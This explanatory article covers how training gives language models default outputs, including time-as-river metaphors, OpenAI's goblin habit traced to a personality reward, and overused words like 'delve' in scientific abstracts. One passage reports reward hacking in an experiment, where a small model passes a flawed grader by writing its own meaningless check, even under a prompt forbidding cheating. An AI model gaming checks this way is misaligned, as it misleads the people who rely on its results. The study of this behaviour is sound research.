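# Default patterns that language models learn in training, and how unreviewed use carries them into production

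## How training gives a model default outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a request, it calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding agents, which write files and run commands to complete programming tasks. People ask these systems for paragraphs, passwords, web pages and software, but usually describe only a small part of what they want. The model fills in the rest, and tends to do so in the same way for everyone.

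An output, or a feature of one, is a default pattern when a model produces it far more often than the request requires and nothing in the request rules it out. The metaphor "time is a river" is a well-studied example. A request for a metaphor about time leaves thousands of comparisons open. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made that request 50 times to each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The preference came from training, not from a rule written by a programmer.

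### From a request to a probability

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones from a fixed vocabulary. The model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

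With many models, researchers can read these probabilities directly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models play rock-paper-scissors and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that stood for each move. In some rounds, a large version of Meta's Llama gave nearly all the probability to one move, so an opponent who knew the probabilities could easily beat it.

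A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model, after the words "Time is a", gives "river" a probability of 0.6, and "thief", "weaver", "train" and "candle" 0.1 each.

| Temperature | "river" | Each of the other four |
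|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.155 |

The higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, but "river" is still more than twice as likely as any other word. No temperature setting can put another word ahead, because temperature raises every probability to the same positive power, which keeps them in the same order. Entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable such a choice is, is counted in bits, where one bit is a fair coin flip. As the temperature rises, the entropy goes from about 0.7 bits to 1.8 and then 2.2, compared with 2.3 for five equally likely words. In a real vocabulary, a high temperature also makes thousands of unsuitable tokens more likely, so the text eventually stops making sense.

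The request has a much stronger effect on the output because it is part of the text the model calculates from. Asking for a metaphor without water in it immediately makes "river" less likely. When the user leaves a detail open, the model fills it in with whatever training made likely.

Models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, which is one reason people leave so much out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested requirements that a developer might have in mind but not write down, such as a summary at the top of the answer. In 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. However, when a new version of a model replaced the old one, performance fell almost twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. Users who rely on a default can lose it without notice when the model's developer changes the model.

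### What each stage of training adds

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. For Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published training data, the collection contained about 6 trillion tokens. The habits a model forms at this stage are associations between words, numbers and pieces of code that often appear together in human writing. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly.

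West and Potts looked for such an association by asking versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model came fairly close to an even spread, with 7 slightly in front. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so the model probably learned this from human text. The lean was much stronger in the versions with further training. They were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model, and Meta's own instruction-following version answered 7 most of the time. The problem persisted when West and Potts adjusted the temperature to account for differences in entropy.

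In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers to instructions and train the model to imitate them. Models tend to pick up habits of form at this stage. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two openly documented training pipelines and found that conventions peculiar to one model, such as its stock openings and closings and its use of headers, became pronounced during fine-tuning. If another model wrote the example answers, the model being trained can also learn that model's habits.

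Next comes preference training, in which raters, who can be people or other models, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers use reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a score, called the reward signal, and trains the model to produce answers that score higher. Others train the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Many add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as sums or code. In this stage the model learns whatever habits pleased the raters or raised the score, such as a certain length, tone or word. A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

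Researchers still disagree about which training stage contributes most to default outputs. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that defaults are already latent in the base model and that fine-tuning brings them out. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which was about the topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still converged on a leading comparison for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though much less for hope. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. The comparison in that metaphor rose to between 48% and 92% of answers if it was already the most common one, but stayed between 1% and 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt deliberately odd food metaphors ("time is a sandwich") at all after one example. For time, the only topic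 on which they varied the number of repetitions, it needed five to seven.

They also showed the habit without fine-tuning. Given a plain opening to complete, the Llama base model produced varied metaphors. When they put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors about time compared it to a river. With the same words in front, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers.

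This is good evidence that pretraining supplies the candidates. It is weaker evidence about which candidate becomes the default, because the leading comparison sometimes changed between the base model and the finished model, and a comparison's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict the outcome. The fine-tuning experiments also used one small model and one kind of task.

In measurements on Olmo 3, the later stages of training played a larger part. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how widely answers varied in meaning after each stage, as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. The version that learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of just two other models lost 62% at fine-tuning and 4% at preference training. A version trained on a broader mix of examples lost 38% at fine-tuning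 and another 23% at preference training. Both kept little more than a third of the original variety. When the developers skipped both stages and applied only reinforcement learning to the base model, it kept 93%. The loss therefore depends heavily on the training data as well as the method.

Some of this loss is beneficial, because the model no longer gives certain wrong answers. In story writing, the two finished versions beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories were much more alike than the base model's. A developer who looks at one answer at a time would see the improvement but miss the similarity.

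*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, across several text and code tasks, the models' output was less varied than the human material it drew on. This suggests that a default is not simply a faithful copy of human habit, although human writers have also compared time to a river since antiquity.

### How much models repeat themselves

The best-known general measurement is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from each of 25 models, at temperature 1. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Nearly identical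 texts score close to 1 on this comparison, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues found that for 79% of combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When they raised the temperature to 2 and filtered out very unlikely tokens, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still scored above 0.7, which is roughly what the mathematics of temperature would suggest. They did not settle what causes the similarity.

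Schaeffer and colleagues argue that comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests sets far too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. In the original team's data, they found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as a river and a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. So a high score alone does not prove that two answers contain the same idea. Some of the effect remains, since the original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, and the Schaeffer team's own models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the first result.

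They also showed that users can change the outcome somewhat by rewording the prompt. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify under the most effective rewordings, one of which gave the model the role of a poet who avoids clichés. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Neither paper had a human baseline. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, added one from a public collection of volunteers' written answers to the same prompts. Across 23 models and 13 languages, average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the gap between same-model and human similarity. This gap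 compares a single model with several people, which Davey and colleagues argue is the comparison that matters because a person hears from many people but tends to consult one model. However, there were only about three human answers per prompt, and in Basque the human answers were more alike than those from different models.

A single similarity score doesn't show whether content or wording is being repeated. Qiu and colleagues used 25 separate measures on 18 models and found that different models shared content much more than wording. The models' stock openings and closings were their most distinctive feature. People may therefore get the same default idea from different models, even though a default phrase can be specific to one model or family. In the 15 models the researchers could follow from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed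 significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Most of the models studied were small, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Why a default is worse than a random error

Random errors vary between responses. One user may get a wrong date and another a wrong name, and either can discover the error by asking again. A default output recurs, so if a model gives one answer with probability 0.6, about 600 of 1,000 people who ask separately will receive it, without seeing that the others did too. This repetition only makes a metaphor dull, but it is more serious when the output contains a flaw, because the same flaw then appears in many places and anyone who finds it in one knows where else to look.

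Forecasting experiments have measured how little information a second opinion from the same model adds. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group provides about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

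Switching to another company's model may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and lists overlapping training data and similar preference training among the possible reasons. Such figures require some caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones.

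Whether a default does harm depends on what happens after the model produces it. An output is in production once it is in actual use, as software running for its users or as text that someone has published or sent. Review is any examination, by a person or a tool, that could change or reject an output before then. Propagation occurs when a default pattern passes from model output into production, and sometimes from there into the data developers use to train later models.

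For any particular default, one has to ask where in training it came from, why the person who requested the output didn't change it, and what researchers have measured in actual use. There is often the least evidence about actual use. For instance, models produced the 750 metaphors about time on request, and nobody knows how many similar metaphors comparing time to a river have reached readers.

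## Goblins in ChatGPT: a reward that spread beyond its purpose

OpenAI has traced one of ChatGPT's default patterns, a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors, to a particular reward. The company first saw the habit clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and described its search for the cause the following April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes typical phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

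After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI did not find them especially alarming at the time. It looked again after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and mentions rose further. Some users were now complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

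### How OpenAI found the reward

ChatGPT let users choose its personality. Each personality had a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The "Nerdy" prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part of the prompt that OpenAI has published does not mention creatures.

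Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the model was not simply reflecting an internet fashion, which should have shown up more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, considers this reasonable but not enough, since internet culture still provides the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining may well have made "goblin" one of many available comparisons, and something later led the model to favour it.

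The Nerdy prompt explained some of the quirkiness, but mentions of goblins and gremlins seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personalities. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers to the same task controls for topic, since a question about fantasy games will produce more goblins than a question about tax and may also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

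This is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with goblins in them, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the word itself or the playful style that the reward was meant to encourage. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and score it again, but OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or another model produced the scores, although raters' own preferences for certain words could have a similar effect. Whether the reward favoured the word or the style makes little difference to the model being trained, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including any odd words in it.

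### How the habit reached other answers

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the word tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, it might also triple from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

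This transfer is possible because every personality runs on the same model. Training changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not limit the effects to requests that start with a particular prompt.

However, another reward or a batch of data from the same period could have caused both rises by making creature words more likely everywhere. OpenAI could rule this out by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and comparing the results. OpenAI describes no such experiment and says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer.

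The increase looks less even in actual use. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which took its numbers from OpenAI's charts, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under Nerdy, by 737% under the "Quirky" personality, by 265% under "Friendly" and by 64% under the default one. They fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". These figures compare two finished models on whatever their users happened to ask, so they don't directly contradict the training result. But they suggest that the habit spread mostly to personalities with a similar tone, and that a businesslike prompt could limit it.

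### The loop through the training data

A reward can also affect later models if a developer reuses the answers that it shaped. OpenAI sets out a loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word then appears more often in rollouts, the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
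5. The model learns from the examples to produce the word more readily.

More goblins then appear in the next set of rollouts, and the loop can start again. The fourth step, supervised fine-tuning, matters most for the spread of the habit. Until then the word earns a reward only under the Nerdy personality, but in fine-tuning the model imitates whatever the example contains. If the example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers. OpenAI does not say how many of the recycled answers had lost the prompt.

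When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit was already in its data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers excluded.

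The Nerdy prompt therefore can't explain the goblins in GPT-5.5, so the cause must lie in training. The recycled examples are the obvious candidate, but OpenAI has not measured how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 may also have had some reinforcement learning with the old reward before OpenAI removed it.

### Which repairs treated the cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4's reasoning version mentioned goblins less often. The retirement removed the prompt that most strongly triggered the habit but did not change the model itself. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. These two fixes address the cause because they change what a model learns, but they can only help models that have not yet gone through the affected training.

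The filter depends on somebody knowing which words to look for. "Goblin" is easy to search for, but a habitual way of building an argument could pass through the same loop, and no list of words would catch it.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company treated the symptom by adding an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction appeared twice in the system prompt, as Gizmodo reported, and became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI published its explanation only after people had found the instruction and started joking about it. PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid". OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

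An instruction not to talk about goblins works only where someone has added it. LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, had no such instruction and found that GPT-5.5 used words like "gremlin" and "troll" more often, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about 'goblins'*. This is independent evidence that the model has the habit, but it doesn't show what caused it.

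### What outsiders could test

OpenAI did not release the reward signal, the rollouts or the fine-tuning data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its investigation. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026) tried to reproduce just the habit, before OpenAI had explained anything. It tested several short prompts on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, running each prompt ten times per model. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. When asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post presented the results as evidence against preference training as the cause.

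OpenAI's account suggests otherwise, and the test was too small to settle the matter. If a word appears in 1% of answers, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of ten won't include it. The prompts also asked about creatures directly, whereas OpenAI had seen the habit in metaphors. One commenter's simpler explanation was that someone at OpenAI had mistaken ordinary jargon for an obsession, since "gremlin" is an old term for a mysterious technical fault. That might explain some of the gremlins in Codex, but it hardly explains the oven examples.

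In the closest experiment so far, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, October 2026) deliberately taught two small open models to talk about goblins. They fine-tuned the models on answers written to include the word, always with the same system prompt, and then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. With a "playful mentor" training prompt, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

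Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default persona, the character it shows when it has no special instructions. They think this persona also influences the model's answers under other prompts. In their explanation, training under a prompt that resembles the default changes the persona, so the habit spreads, while training under a more distinctive prompt mostly leaves the persona unchanged. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average internal activity under each prompt was from its activity under the default. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits tended to spread less beyond their training prompt when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

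This may not conflict with OpenAI's account, even though Nerdy is also a playful mentor and its goblin habit spread beyond it, because the two measurements are different. OpenAI compared relative rises, which can be equal even when one rate is far higher than the other, while Zhao and colleagues compared rates in percentage points. Earlier training also matters. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is expected, since the first round had already taught the habit without a special prompt. But a first round of goblin training also made a different habit spread more widely, cutting the gap for agreeing with users' wrong solutions from 20.7 points to 7.4. Recycled answers in OpenAI's fine-tuning data could have had a similar effect, but the experiment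 can't show that they did.

None of the goblin experiments used a reward, but Zhao and colleagues used one in a separate test. The smaller model solved programming problems under a "Programmer" prompt, and a flawed grader let it pass by writing its own meaningless check. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. This supports OpenAI's central claim more directly than the goblin experiments do, because a behaviour rewarded under one prompt appeared just as often under another. However, cheating on code may spread differently from a figure of speech.

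They also tried a repair that OpenAI does not mention. During training, they added a penalty whenever the model's answers under the default prompt drifted from the original model's. In the goblin experiment, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed high, at 61.0%. In the programming test, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain. A developer could use this method without knowing which word to look for. However, the evidence so far comes from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

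### Similar reports from other developers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has reported a comparable habit with less explanation. According to its published description of Claude Mythos, the model brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* recounts this without mentioning a search for the cause. Mother Jones compared the goblins to the repeated remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That comparison is weaker, because xAI blamed an unauthorised modification by an employee rather than a side effect of training.

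Developers have kept adjusting their models' language since then. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews evidence up to 1 October 2026, reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September and replaced it three days later with a "repetition-mitigated" version under the same name. OpenAI published a note that month on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two of its GPT-6 models. OpenAI also began to publish reports of odd model behaviour before it had fully explained the behaviour, according to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026). Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models, so it is unclear how well the goblin repairs have held.

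## Overused words in scientific papers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words that language models favour, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", quickly became far more common in scientific abstracts. Researchers call them marker words. This is the best-documented case of a default pattern reaching production, because scientific archives hold millions of dated texts from before and after the change. The cause is harder to establish than it was for the goblins, because outside researchers can't search OpenAI's rewards as OpenAI did and have to work with open models and volunteers.

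### Looking for the cause

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no evidence for the simplest explanation of these overused words, that models repeat what they have read. They identified 21 words that became much more common in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors. These words were far rarer in older abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing. They were also not especially common in any one variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that the model learned "delve" from raters who speak Nigerian English. However, the collections they searched were only stand-ins for OpenAI's unpublished training data, and most of the regional English samples contained only about a million words.

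As with metaphors about time, frequency alone does not seem to decide which word becomes a default. When Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick a word for *The One-Word Census*, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Of the 122 different words the models gave, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in general English.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions. They gave both versions the first half of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had them continue the text. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times per million in Instruct's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

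The percentage increases are less reliable than they look. In 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences, so a single occurrence more or less could have greatly changed the reported rise of more than 8,000% for "nuanced". But Instruct used the word more than a hundred times, too many to be an accident. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves of the abstracts.

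Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most plausible cause of the overuse. Their comparison can't isolate it, because the Instruct model also went through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and tool-use training. They argue that none of these steps is known to make a model overuse words, but later evidence weakens that argument. Parikh followed three openly documented training pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning moved models the most towards the answers that most models share, while later stages changed little. Parikh's prompts asked for single words, so the result may not apply to whole abstracts.

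A test on longer texts also found no effect of preference training. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in papers on natural language processing (NLP). They had three versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The model used the phrase no more often after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. But this small model used it in only a minority of its papers at every stage, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic used it in nearly all of theirs. The habit in commercial models could still come from preference training on the companies' private data.

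### What raters preferred

If preference training is responsible for the overused words, raters should like texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward tested this by having Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from short lists of keywords. They scored each version by adding up its words, giving more weight to words whose use had increased most between the base model and Instruct. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of similar length. They left out any version containing the best-known marker words, such as "delve" and "realm", because participants might have recognised them.

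The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such regions. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

This preference is small and calls for caution for several reasons. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), mostly for failing attention checks, and they note that such rates are common in online studies. But people who rate answers for AI companies often work quickly and for low pay, so the excluded participants may have resembled them more closely than those who remained did. The paired texts could also have differed in other ways that coincided with the word choices, such as sentence structure.

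The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs of texts. It gives the same 52.4% and a very high significance score, but that score compares the result with zero instead of the 50% expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not enough to rule out chance.

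"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit the explanation well either. Participants chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. In their earlier study, 201 participants in India showed no significant preference overall but similarly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Raters who worked before these words became notorious may have reacted differently, but experiments can no longer recruit people who have never seen ChatGPT's style.

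### How a slight preference can grow

The mathematics of preference training gives an idea of how much a model can amplify a slight preference. Besides rewarding preferred answers, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from the version they started with. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible balance between reward and penalty is:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(reward / beta)

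Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and ∝ means "proportional to". Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If two kinds of answer differ only in whether they contain a certain feature, the rescaling cancels out in their ratio, so training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(gap / beta), where the gap is the difference in reward.

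In the usual model of paired comparisons, the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters choose answers with the feature 52.4% of the time, the gap is ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. With a beta of 0.1, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(0.96), or about 2.6. A feature that appeared in 10% of answers goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2.6 to 9, so it now appears in about 22.5% of answers.

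This is an illustration, and the beta is an assumption. The result depends strongly on it:

| Assumed beta | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the feature, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93% |

The uncertainty in the experiment matters just as much. Juzek and Ward's regression implies a 95% range of about 49% to 55.5%. With beta fixed at 0.1, that range would put the final share between 8% and 50%. The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. And participants compared texts that differed in many words, so 52.4% is not the preference for any single word.

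A slight preference could therefore be enough to create a habit, but this doesn't explain every marker word. "Nuanced" became about 85 times as frequent between the two versions of Llama. At a beta of 0.1, that would require raters to choose answers with the word about 61% of the time, but in the experiment they tended to avoid such answers. A weaker penalty, several rounds of training, the example answers used in fine-tuning, or typicality bias (raters' general preference for familiar text) could explain the discrepancy.

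Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest another reason why training doesn't correct the habit. They report that raters in open preference data, and models trained to imitate raters, favour answers containing "rather than". A rater comparing two short answers may reasonably like a phrase that makes a claim sound careful. The phrase becomes tiresome only when it recurs throughout a long text or a whole literature, and raters can't notice that by comparing single answers. This explanation is a conjecture, and the Tülu results don't support it.

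### How far the words have spread

To measure the spread, researchers need to know how often a word would have appeared without chatbots. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from Covid studies, which estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 14.4 million PubMed abstracts published between 2010 and June 2024 contained each word, projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024, and compared the projection with the actual 2024 figure.

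"Delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as expected. Common words had smaller relative increases but affected more papers. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

Vocabulary changes for many reasons, so Kobak and colleagues looked for the same effect in earlier years. The pandemic also brought a large rise in new vocabulary, but almost all of those words described subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. No medical discovery or world event explains why so many researchers started writing "showcasing" in the same year.

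The researchers then measured the share of abstracts containing at least one of 222 rarer style words. It was about 11 percentage points higher than expected, and a separate group of ten common words gave nearly the same result. They concluded that a model had processed at least 10% of abstracts from 2024, which would mean about 150,000 papers a year. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a later figure of at least 13.5%, based on more than 15 million abstracts. Both figures are minimum estimates because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the listed words.

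Two members of the same team have since tried to estimate the actual share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million English-language open-access papers published from 2017 to 2025. They used 379 marker words from the earlier work and projected each word's frequency from its 2018 to 2022 trend.

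The improvement is easiest to see with an ordinary word, "these". In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained it, while the trend predicted 33%. The earlier method would take the difference, 17 percentage points, as the minimum share of abstracts that a model had worked on. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so the increase could only come from the other 67%. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives 0.25, so a model had worked on at least 25% of the abstracts.

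The same reasoning works as a formula. Let *s* be the share of papers that a model worked on, *h* the share of human-written papers that contain the word, and *m* the share of model-assisted papers that contain it. The observed share of all papers that contain the word is then *q* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sm*, which gives *s* = (*q* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*). Nobody can observe *m*, but it is at most 1, so *s* is at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*).

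This minimum can still be far too low for a single word, because many model-assisted papers don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers with at least one word from a large set. As the set grows, nearly every model-assisted paper contains one of its words, *m* approaches 1, and the minimum approaches the true share. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They chose the set that gave the highest estimate within a limit on statistical error. In tests on simulated data with known answers, the method was always correct to within two percentage points.

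Researchers estimate that 77% of papers from 2025 showed signs of model use, rising to 89% in December. A paper counts if a model edited any part of it enough to leave a trace, so these figures don't measure how much of the text models wrote. When the researchers took one random 255-word passage from each paper, the December estimate was 40%. Using passages of equal length also allows a fair comparison between sections, since a longer section gives a model more chances to leave a marker word.

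| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Whole section | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |

Discussion passages were about twice as likely as Methods passages to show signs of model use. Authors may find models more useful for interpreting and framing their results than for recording their laboratory work. Model-written technical descriptions may also contain fewer marker words, which would make model use harder to detect there.

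The differences between countries are even larger. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. South Korea had the highest figure among the 20 countries with the most papers, at 85%, followed by China at 82%. The United Kingdom had the lowest, at 28%.

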